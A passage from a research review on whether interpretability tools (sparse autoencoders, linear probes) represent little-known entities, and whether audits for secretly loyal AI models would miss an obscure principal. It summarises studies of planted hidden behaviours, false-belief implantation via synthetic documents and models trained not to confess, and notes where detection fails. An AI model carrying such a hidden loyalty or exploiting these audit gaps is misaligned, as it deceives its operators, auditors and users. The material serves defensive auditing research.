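They then checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt like "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude explained what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have narrowly passed, but one for "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed.

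Concepts that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, and very rare ones almost never did. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the three curves nearly coincided.

With 12 million live features, the threshold is a little below once per 12 million tokens. A name that appears once per million tokens is at least ten times more frequent than the threshold, so it very likely has its own feature. A name that appears once per 100 million tokens is about eight times too rare. Giving it a feature would take about 100 million live features, or nearly 300 million in total if 65% were dead again.

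A name that appears once per 100 million tokens is not especially obscure, since it would have 20,000 mentions in 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A company with 1,000 mentions would appear once per 2 billion tokens, and a dictionary would need about 2 billion live features to represent it. Yet Merullo and colleagues found reliable linear maps in OLMo-7B for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together about 1,000 times on average in a 2-trillion-token corpus. The two results come from different models and their counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can have usable information about many entities that a dictionary of this size leaves out.

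Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest sparse autoencoder.

The threshold is less certain for people and companies because none of the four categories includes them. The concepts were also single words with few other meanings, while most names of people and companies have several tokens and may be shared. The frequencies came from string searches for each word, so the count for the element lead included other uses of "lead". The test also covered only the five most active features, so it could have missed a weaker feature specific to the concept.

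The count of live features may also be too low. A feature that responded only to a name that appears once per 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of staying inactive over 10 million tokens and being counted as dead. The coverage test could still find it, because the prompt contains the name.

A larger uncertainty is whether a concept's frequency matters in Claude's training data or in the autoencoders'. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's pretraining data, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. A rarely mentioned element may lack a feature because Claude represents it weakly, or because the autoencoder saw too few examples to learn a feature for it even though Claude represents it well. They say their data can't separate the two explanations.

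### Larger dictionaries

Making the dictionary larger is the obvious remedy, and in Claude it did add features for rarer concepts. A group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. But some of the new features were finer versions of existing ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common pattern in which many of a larger dictionary's features are only more selective versions of existing ones.

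Michaud and colleagues show that a single common concept could take up most of an autoencoder's features. If a concept varies continuously, like position on a circle, the autoencoder can keep reducing its loss by assigning more features to smaller and smaller pieces of the circle. In one simulation, a very common continuous concept took up most of the dictionary, and an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. It is unknown whether this happens in language models. The problem may be mild in practice, because extra features soon stopped reducing the loss when the artificial data varied in distance from the center as well as in angle.

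Artificial data also lets researchers check a dictionary against the features that generated the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated hidden states from 16,384 known features, with frequencies that follow a version of Zipf's law. Every feature is linear, as sparse autoencoders are designed to handle. They recommend testing dictionaries of only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for real language models always have fewer features than the model does. None of the five types of autoencoder they trained recovered the features perfectly.

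### Where an entity without a feature can be

If a dictionary has no feature for a company, the model may have no distinct representation of it, or it may represent the company with a combination of features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State could together identify New York City. A German machine-tool maker might similarly activate features for Germany, manufacturing and family firms. But a competitor might activate the same features, so an auditor could read them and still not know which company they refer to.

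Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from image models with concepts that people had labeled in the images. Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. For example, one feature might respond to stripes and another to a bird's belly, so that only the pair identifies a striped belly.

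Rare text seems to depend on such combinations more than common text does. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the rarer a short sequence of tokens is, the more features it activates and the less accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its hidden states. An auditor should expect the same pattern for an obscure name, though the study did not specifically select names.

The entity may also be in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt states accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, so up to 35% could be missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts earlier work which found that a linear map from the hidden state could predict much of the error. Such a map could not predict pure noise, so the error probably contains linear features that the dictionary has not learned.

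The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that recovered some of those features. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept an existing autoencoder fixed and trained a second one, with 1,024 features, to predict the first one's error on specialized text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, adding the second autoencoder raised the variance explained from 57% to 72% on chemistry, from 46% to 73% on Russian text and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates. On general text, the variance explained changed by less than one percentage point.

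The new features also differed in meaning. One responded to the formation of supramolecular structures, while the nearest features in the original dictionary responded to protein databases, scientific measurements and mineralogy terms. The language model had not changed, so its hidden states must already have contained this information. However, the domains were broad and the second autoencoder trained on a billion tokens of each, so the experiment doesn't show that the error contains a recoverable feature for every small company.

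Whether an autoencoder finds a feature for an entity also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer component of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A company without a feature in one autoencoder might therefore have one in another trained on the same model and text, so an auditor who has trained only one has weak evidence that the model lacks a feature for that company.

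### Autoencoders for rare concepts

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made rare concepts more common in the autoencoder's training text. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and used a retriever to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web collection. They then fine-tuned a general 16,384-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text.

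To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, then calculated the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared on at least one list. The specialized autoencoder covered many more of the rare tokens than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection. This measure is indirect, because a token that a feature promotes may not match the concept that activates the feature.

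They also changed how the autoencoder averages its losses. Ordinary training uses the plain average over N examples, in which a few badly rebuilt ones count for little. Muhamed and colleagues used a tilted loss:

L_t = (1/t) · log( (1/N) Σ exp(t · L_i) )

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the plain average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the plain average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 2.86. Training then reduces the largest errors first, and rare concepts often cause them. The resulting features detect more of the rare concepts but are less precise, so they are less suitable for controlling one concept at a time.

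In a practical test, a small classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses relied partly on gender to tell the professions apart. Removing gender-related features reduced this reliance. Specialized autoencoders gave 12.5% higher accuracy than general ones on the group the classifier handled worst. Five biographies were enough to retrieve the specialized autoencoders' training text.

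O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. On medical text, these explained 15–20% more variance than general autoencoders of similar size and left less linearly predictable error. One of their features responded to infectious mononucleosis, while one of the general autoencoder's features active on medical text responded to the word "often".

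These experiments help answer the question that Templeton's data could not. They change the autoencoder's training text but not the language model, and new features appear, so at least some concepts lack a feature because the training text contained too little about them. The experiments don't rule out that the model also represents rarer concepts less distinctly.

An auditor could use the same approach for a particular company, but would soon run short of text that mentions it. Suppose the auditor collects 10 million tokens about the company's industry, in which the company's name appears 50 times, and trains a dictionary with 16,384 live features. The name appears once per 200,000 tokens. If Templeton's threshold holds for such a small, specialized dictionary, which is untested, the name would need to appear about once per 16,000 tokens, or 610 times in total. The features would more likely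 represent the industry than the company. Artificial text about the company would supply more mentions, but a feature learned from it might respond to information in the text, which the model's weights may not contain.

Vafaii and colleagues changed the learning rule instead of the text. Their autoencoder, BeFOND, divides each update by a measure of how often the features are active, so that under idealized conditions it learns common and rare features equally fast. It also identifies the active features over several rounds, as overlapping features compete to explain the same hidden state. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any other method tested.

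On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's results kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 features, while the other methods' results mostly leveled off. At the largest size, classifiers using a single BeFOND feature averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for existing autoencoders trained on 160 times as many tokens. BeFOND takes more compute to run because of its extra rounds.

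Its benefit for obscure names is harder to predict. The rarest features in the artificial data have a base frequency of about once per 2,000 samples, far higher than that of any little-known company. BeFOND also trained on only 50 million tokens of real text, so a name that appears once per 100 million tokens was probably absent, and no learning rule can learn a name that isn't in the data.

### Finding unknown concepts or testing for known ones

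Researchers also debate whether sparse autoencoders are the right tool when they already know which concept to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders are better at finding concepts nobody thought to specify than at detecting known ones. They start from two large evaluations published in 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than ones that used the hidden states directly, including when examples were scarce or labels were wrong. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including logistic regression and asking a language model.

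Peng and colleagues attribute this to lost information. The features are computed from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the state does, and they lose some because they reconstruct the state imperfectly. For a rare company, the lost information may be what distinguishes it.

The successes they cite differ in that the researchers did not have to guess in advance which concept to look for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets and found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. Researchers can also check such a finding by other means, so an unreliable feature matters less than it would in a detector.

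One objection is that the most important problems involve known concepts, so success at discovering unknown ones is little reason to invest in sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues reply that many open questions in auditing, medicine and social science start without a specified concept. Another objection is that they distinguish too sharply between discovering concepts and working with known ones, because newer methods have made autoencoders more competitive on known concepts. They accept this and say they don't rule out using autoencoders for known concepts.

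Templeton and colleagues also found an advantage for features when there are very few examples. They built directions for several known concepts by subtracting the hidden states of negative examples from those of positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most strongly. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as expected, even for concepts where steering with a feature had worked. They tested only a handful of cases and caution against concluding that such directions are useless in general. Kantamneni ran broader tests with scarce data and found no such advantage, but measured detection rather than steering.

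An auditor who suspects a particular company can train a probe for it, even if a sparse autoencoder has no feature for that company. Without a suspect, the auditor has more reason to use a sparse autoencoder, but can find only what its features represent, and little-known companies are among the things those features are most likely to leave out.

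## Does later training strengthen a little-known entity's representation?

Later training can teach a model facts about a person or company that its pretraining text hardly mentioned, so pretraining frequency alone doesn't determine how well a model represents an entity. In pretraining, a model can forget what it learned from one mention of an obscure company long before it reaches the next. If someone then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 documents about the company, each 500 tokens long, the mentions are about 500 tokens apart, and the model has almost no time to forget between them. How much it learns still depends on how the documents present the facts.

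### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Early results were discouraging. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, on questions from EntityQuestions. They asked the model each question with ten prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and labeled the fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model for up to 50 passes over the data, by which point it answered every training question correctly.

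The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined with further training. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

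A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across training sets and passes:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on question types absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model was learning, in general, to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" seemed to prevent this. With half the training facts unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes.

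The model saw each new fact as a single question and answer, repeated in the same wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on such repetition store facts in a form that is hard to use. The test questions covered other facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could use the new ones elsewhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. More frequent mentions of a company after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the model knows more about it.

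In *How do language models learn facts?*, a small model fine-tuned on new invented people lost much of what it knew about earlier ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the earlier people only partly prevented this. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention layers behaved the same way, so the researchers attribute the loss to changes in the MLPs.

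Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, found that the format of training text strongly affects how well models learn new facts. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. In larger experiments, they taught Gemini models 20 facts about a single entity with about 200,000 characters of text. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on most tests, even for filling a gap in a Wikipedia-style article. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text grew in proportion. The models also used the new facts poorly in multi-step reasoning, including facts they could state when asked directly.

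In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models learned about invented entities roughly as well as about real ones, which suggests that a model can learn facts about a name that was absent from its pretraining data. Each invented entity was matched to a real one from Wikipedia, but the real ones included a little-known species of comb jelly, so the experiments don't compare famous names with obscure ones.

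### How many documents it takes

Much larger amounts of varied text can teach a model facts that it also uses in other contexts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many kinds of documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. They taught 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The full training set for each claim had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

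In tests with smaller training sets, the models typically began to adopt a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. More text helped with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Too little text may explain why articles worked so badly for Zhao and colleagues, whose training sets had only 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

The claims also affected tasks that didn't mention them. The model used the false baking temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and Slocum and colleagues tested whether the temperature affected estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, more varied documents made little difference to results on direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect ones like these.

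They then used linear probes to check whether the model represented the claims as true. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. But it gave similar results when the claim was only in the prompt, so a positive result from this probe doesn't show that the claim is in the weights.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B with 60 topics: 20 with implanted false claims, 20 with implanted true ones and 20 left alone. They trained probes on 59 topics to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted falsehoods, and tested them on the remaining topic. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's pretraining data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. New facts about an obscure company would probably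 resemble the missed claims, because the model has learned little that contradicts them.

Most of these claims concern things the model already knew, such as cakes. *Fresh in memory* (2025) comes closer to the case of an unknown name. The study replaced entity names with random strings, such as "sjdhf", and fine-tuned a model on one group of entities after another. The model's hidden states for questions about these strings linearly encoded how recently it had been trained on each group. Linear probes for training order were tested on entities left out of the probes' training, and the signal persisted through further training on mixed data. Fine-tuning can therefore give a previously meaningless name a property that a linear probe can detect. But every entity in a group shares that property, so it doesn't identify any one of them.

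*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents and questions about fictional events that researchers could use to separate learned facts from memorized wording. No study found so far uses such material to test whether the linear maps described earlier, such as from a company to its headquarters, work on entities a model learned about only in fine-tuning.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that a model internally rejects what it has learned. They fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact, and used a linear map to translate middle-layer hidden states into words. When a model answered questions about its own implanted fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared no more strongly than for true facts, but they appeared more strongly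 for false facts it had not been trained on.

Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on documents about a single fact also made the models worse at telling real entities from invented ones. They averaged the probability of "real" over 24 real entities and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, and this difference shrank after fine-tuning. An auditor who uses invented names as a comparison may therefore get different results from them before and after fine-tuning, even with the same probe.

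### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its hidden states on unrelated inputs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models that played a word-guessing game and one whose outputs favored cats.

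For each model, they took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed

δ_j = h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original)

where h_j is the middle layer's hidden state at token j. They averaged δ_j over the samples for each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned on false baking facts produced words such as "Culinary" and turned a request for a joke into a recipe.

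Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

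For an obscure company, the traces might reveal the industry but not the name, because the translation method lists single tokens and a rare name usually splits into several. This is an inference, since Minder and colleagues did not vary how well known the subjects were. The method also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by always representing baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lies along δ with the same part from the original model. In all three models, predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse, and in two of them predictions on ordinary text improved.

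Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. One web page for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues therefore expect stronger traces in test models, which researchers often train on a single subject, than in real assistants, which developers train on varied data with several aims. They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training.

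Finding no trace of an entity in a model is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about it. When Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of web text, their 70-billion-parameter model still adopted most of the claims.

### Knowing about an entity and favoring it

So far, this section has mostly covered what a model knows about an entity. A model can also have a disposition toward an entity, which is a tendency to behave differently when the entity comes up. For example, it might recommend a company more often than the company's products deserve. Training can change a model's knowledge of an entity without changing its disposition toward it, or the reverse.

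*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports good results from about 9,600 documents totaling 20.5 million tokens. But the models could often recall the implanted facts when asked and still fail to use them in a task where they were relevant. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer a certain programming style but not apply it when rewriting code.

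By contrast, the model that preferred cats was fine-tuned only on number sequences, so it had no new facts about cats to learn. The agent still identified the preference from the activation differences alone. But cats are very common in pretraining text, so the model already had a strong representation of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a similar preference for an obscure company would be as easy to detect.

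A model may also need less information to learn a disposition than to learn facts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model matched the answers to the right tone 96.3% of the time. They estimate that learning a tone takes about five bits, while the Wikipedia articles contained hundreds of separate facts. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to treat a company differently without learning its founder, headquarters or products, but these experiments did not test that.

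A quiz about a company can therefore fail to detect a model's disposition toward it, and a model may do well on the quiz without having one. Secret loyalty is a disposition, so an auditor needs evidence about the model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

### When a rare entity would stay weakly represented

We have found no study so far that gives entities with different pretraining frequencies the same later training and then compares the model's hidden states for them. The rest of this section is inferred from the experiments above.

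A rare entity would most likely remain weakly represented if later training seldom mentions it. General training as an assistant teaches the model little about a small company that doesn't appear in the examples. Many mentions might not help much either if they all repeat the same sentence. The model may also forget some of what it learned if it is then trained for a long time on other subjects, as in Chang's experiment.

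The effect of training that changes only behavior is harder to predict. The company's name might come to strongly affect the model's answers but still elicit few facts about the company. Its representation would then be strong in one of the senses discussed earlier and weak in another.

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of varied documents about a company leaves much less reason to expect a weak representation, however rare the company was in pretraining. But an auditor using a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary web text could still miss that representation. The company's name would still be rare in that text, so the autoencoder would probably have no feature for the company even if the model now represented it strongly.

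## Would a search built on famous principals miss a little-known one?

It could, though no study found so far has measured how often. An auditor might leave a little-known name off the list of suspects, or use a pattern or threshold that works only for famous names. In the closest experiment, a search detected loyalties to invented principals perfectly, but it needed a comparison model that a real auditor would rarely have.

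### What the search has to find

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. They call this actor the principal, which could be a state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. Their definition covers only loyalties that someone instilled on purpose. A narrow loyalty might take effect only when the input contains a password, while a broad one could lead the model to look for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation.

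Kwon and colleagues would search a model's internals for signs that one entity has a special status in guiding the model's actions, compared with control entities. A good opinion of the entity isn't enough, since a model can praise Toyota's cars without slanting its advice on safety law in the company's favor. The researchers warn that a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of an entity, and that a narrow loyalty may leave less to find.

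In the earlier essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that a model using its own judgment to serve a principal has to represent who the principal is and what it wants. A simple backdoor, which links a trigger to a fixed response, doesn't require this. A commenter replied that models already know what well-known organizations want, so a short instruction to serve the Chinese Communist Party would be enough, but the same instruction for the fictional "North Birmingham Union of Industrial Pipefitters and Spanner-carriers" would have less predictable results.

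An attacker with an obscure principal may therefore have to teach the model about it first. A loyalty that requires little knowledge, such as always recommending one supplier, might not need this step, so the principal could stay as obscure to the model as before.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits of a model's answers alone detected almost nothing unless the auditor already knew the principal, which is the main reason to search a model's internals.

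### A search in five steps

There is no standard procedure yet, but a search for a favored entity could work like this.

1. *List the candidates.* The auditor lists the people, organizations and states that someone might want the model to serve, and chooses control entities that are unlikely principals.
2. *Collect hidden states.* The auditor writes a set of scenarios, such as an official asking whether a firm should get a contract, and runs each one with every name in turn. This gives a hidden state h(e, t) for entity e in scenario t, taken at the name's last token or just before the model gives its advice.
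3. *Learn a direction.* The auditor takes models with known loyalties to reference principals and finds a direction w that separates those principals from other entities. The simplest choice is the average hidden state for the principals minus the average for the others.
4. *Score.* Each entity's score is the average of w·h(e, t) over the scenarios.
5. *Set a threshold.* The auditor might choose the score that only 1% of the controls exceed, then examine any candidate above it more closely.

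The third step assumes that the reference models and the suspect model arrange their hidden states in the same way, which is most plausible if they share a base model. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests a version that needs no loyal models, in which investigators train probes for concepts such as authority or deference and check whether the probes respond to a description of the candidate.

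### Where obscurity could matter

The first step fails if the auditor doesn't think of the principal. Even if the name is on the list, obscurity can cause problems at each later step.

When the auditor collects hidden states, the model may confuse the candidate with another entity. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, linear classifiers identified which entity a hidden state referred to with an F1 score of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They did best about a fifth of the way through the model, at layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2 7B. A loyalty that affects the model's advice may be easier to detect in later layers, where the classifiers identified the entity less accurately. If the model confuses a small firm with a famous namesake, the search may measure the model's attitude to the namesake or lead the auditor to suspect the wrong company.

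The direction may also fail to transfer to a little-known principal. If the model represents loyalty to Russia along one direction and loyalty to a small company along another, the company's score will stay low however loyal the model is. One reason to expect this is that linear maps for facts are less reliable when the facts are rare, though this evidence may not apply because a loyalty is not a fact about an entity. Searching with sparse autoencoder features would not avoid the problem, because a rare name probably has no feature of its own.

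The last step can fail even if the direction works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among controls (companies the model isn't loyal to), famous ones score 5 on average and obscure ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold that flags 1% of famous controls is 5 + 2.33 ≈ 7.3. For obscure controls, it is 4.3.

| Principal (invented numbers) | Score without loyalty | Score with loyalty | Famous controls (7.3) | Similar controls |
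|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous company | 5 | 9 | Found | Found (7.3) |
| Obscure company, strong signal | 2 | 6 | Missed | Found (4.3) |
| Obscure company, weak signal | 2 | 3 | Missed | Missed (4.3) |

Better controls help the search find the obscure company if the loyalty raises its score as much as it would a famous company's, but not if the loyalty barely changes the score. A threshold based on famous names can also produce false alarms. If obscure companies' scores averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 3, about 22% of those companies would exceed 7.3 without any loyalty.

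Older research on word representations shows that frequency can distort scores like these. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared human judgments with cosine similarities from BERT, an early language model. Cosine similarity understated how similar frequent words were to other words, and even to other uses of the same word. Zhou and colleagues traced this to how often the words appeared in the training data. The effect remained after they controlled for words having several meanings.

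*Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) suggests that cosine similarity is too low for frequent words because it divides by the norm, and frequent words have larger norms. A raw dot product such as w·h grows with the norm, so it could instead be too high for frequent words. An auditor therefore can't correct for obscurity just by adding a few points to every rare name's score.

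Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found a similar distortion when measuring gender bias with word embeddings, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. Two common types of embedding tended to show a male bias in frequent words, and one of them also tended to show a female bias in rare words. The pattern remained when they trained the embeddings on randomly shuffled text, where words have no real association with gender, so frequency alone had produced the apparent bias. A measure based on co-occurrence counts showed no clear dependence on frequency, which suggests that the choice of score can reduce the problem.

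All three studies concern older models and single words. They are a good reason to check a loyalty score for frequency effects, but they can't be used to predict how large those effects would be in a current model.

### Loyalties to invented principals

The most direct test of an internal search is *LoyalLens*, a July 2026 hackathon project by 2vane. 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. The loyal model's training answers favored an invented principal, and the control model's were neutral. 2vane then gave both models the same prompts and trained a linear probe to tell from a hidden state which model had produced it.

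The probe separated the models perfectly (AUROC 1.00), including on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held for models from two families, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The principals were invented, so they presumably never appeared in the pretraining text. A probe can therefore detect loyalty to a principal that was absent from pretraining, at least in models this small.

The direction that worked for one principal did not work for another, so 2vane claims only to detect loyalty to a particular principal, not loyalty in general. A search that learns its direction from Russia might also fail on a small company. But rarity can't explain the failure in 2vane, because all its principals were equally unknown. If a direction learned from Russia failed on a small company, an auditor would have to check whether it also failed on China before blaming the company's obscurity.

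The perfect score also depends on the matched control, a model trained on the same data without the loyalty, which an auditor doesn't normally have. 2vane anticipates the objection that any two fine-tuned models are easy to separate, and replies that only the 120 or so tokens could have caused the difference here. That is a good argument about the cause, but the probe may have learned the effects of those particular tokens and nothing that loyalties have in common, which would also explain why the direction didn't transfer. A pair of models whose data differed in 120 tokens about a favorite color might be just as easy to separate.

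2vane also tested whether the models treated the principal's interests as a reason to act. A regression on the models' decisions found a constant preference for the principal, but not one that grew with what the principal stood to gain. By Kwon's standard, the models came closer to liking the principal than to serving it, so the probe may not work on a model that actively pursues a principal's interests.

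Another project from the same hackathon, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty by changing only the entity's name and comparing the answers. The model recommended strict scrutiny for a control company but excused the target's dominance of its market. The second step of the search uses the same name swap but compares hidden states instead of answers. With only one control company, it is hard to tell a planted loyalty from a preference the model already had.

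### Loyalties to Russia and to Anthropic's researchers

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with well-known principals. They trained 56 versions of the model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating other users normally.

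For each behavior, the researchers trained some models on synthetic documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, helped less:

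| Models | Chat alone | Average with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents, milder training against confession | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations, milder training against confession | 33.5% | 34.4% |

Internal tools made the agent 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on the models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders and a method that translates middle-layer hidden states into words helped little on any type of model.

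None of the internal tools helped the agent find the bias toward Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another with a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from different AI companies. An internal search can miss favoritism toward a well-known organization, so missing it toward an obscure one would not by itself show that obscurity was the cause.

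We can learn less from these results about a search that starts from a list of names. The sparse autoencoder tool collected the most active features on 50 general prompts, and the agent had to guess what they implied. The tool did not score Russia against other countries. The overall rates also combine all 14 behaviors, so they don't measure how well the tools detect loyalty in particular. Sheshadri and colleagues used some of the Russia models while developing the tools, so those models are a weak test of how well the tools would detect a new loyalty.

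### Are there few enough principals to list?

Kwon argues that the list of actors who could plausibly be the principal of a secret loyalty is finite, even if it is long. Dave Banerjee, who studies the security of AI systems, puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25: senior officials in adversarial and allied governments and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to a leading company's training systems brings the list to between 500 and 2,000.

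The argument is persuasive because few people have the access or resources to tamper with a leading model. A short list also keeps false alarms manageable. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 25 innocent candidates produce one false alarm in every four audits on average, while 2,000 produce about 20 per audit. Kwon cautions that each check is resource-intensive, since it may involve testing the model's behavior in many contexts.

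But a short list of candidates can still include little-known people. Most engineers at an AI company have very little written about them, and they make up most of Banerjee's longer list. An auditor could get their names from staff records but would still face the harder problems of confusion, transfer and thresholds.

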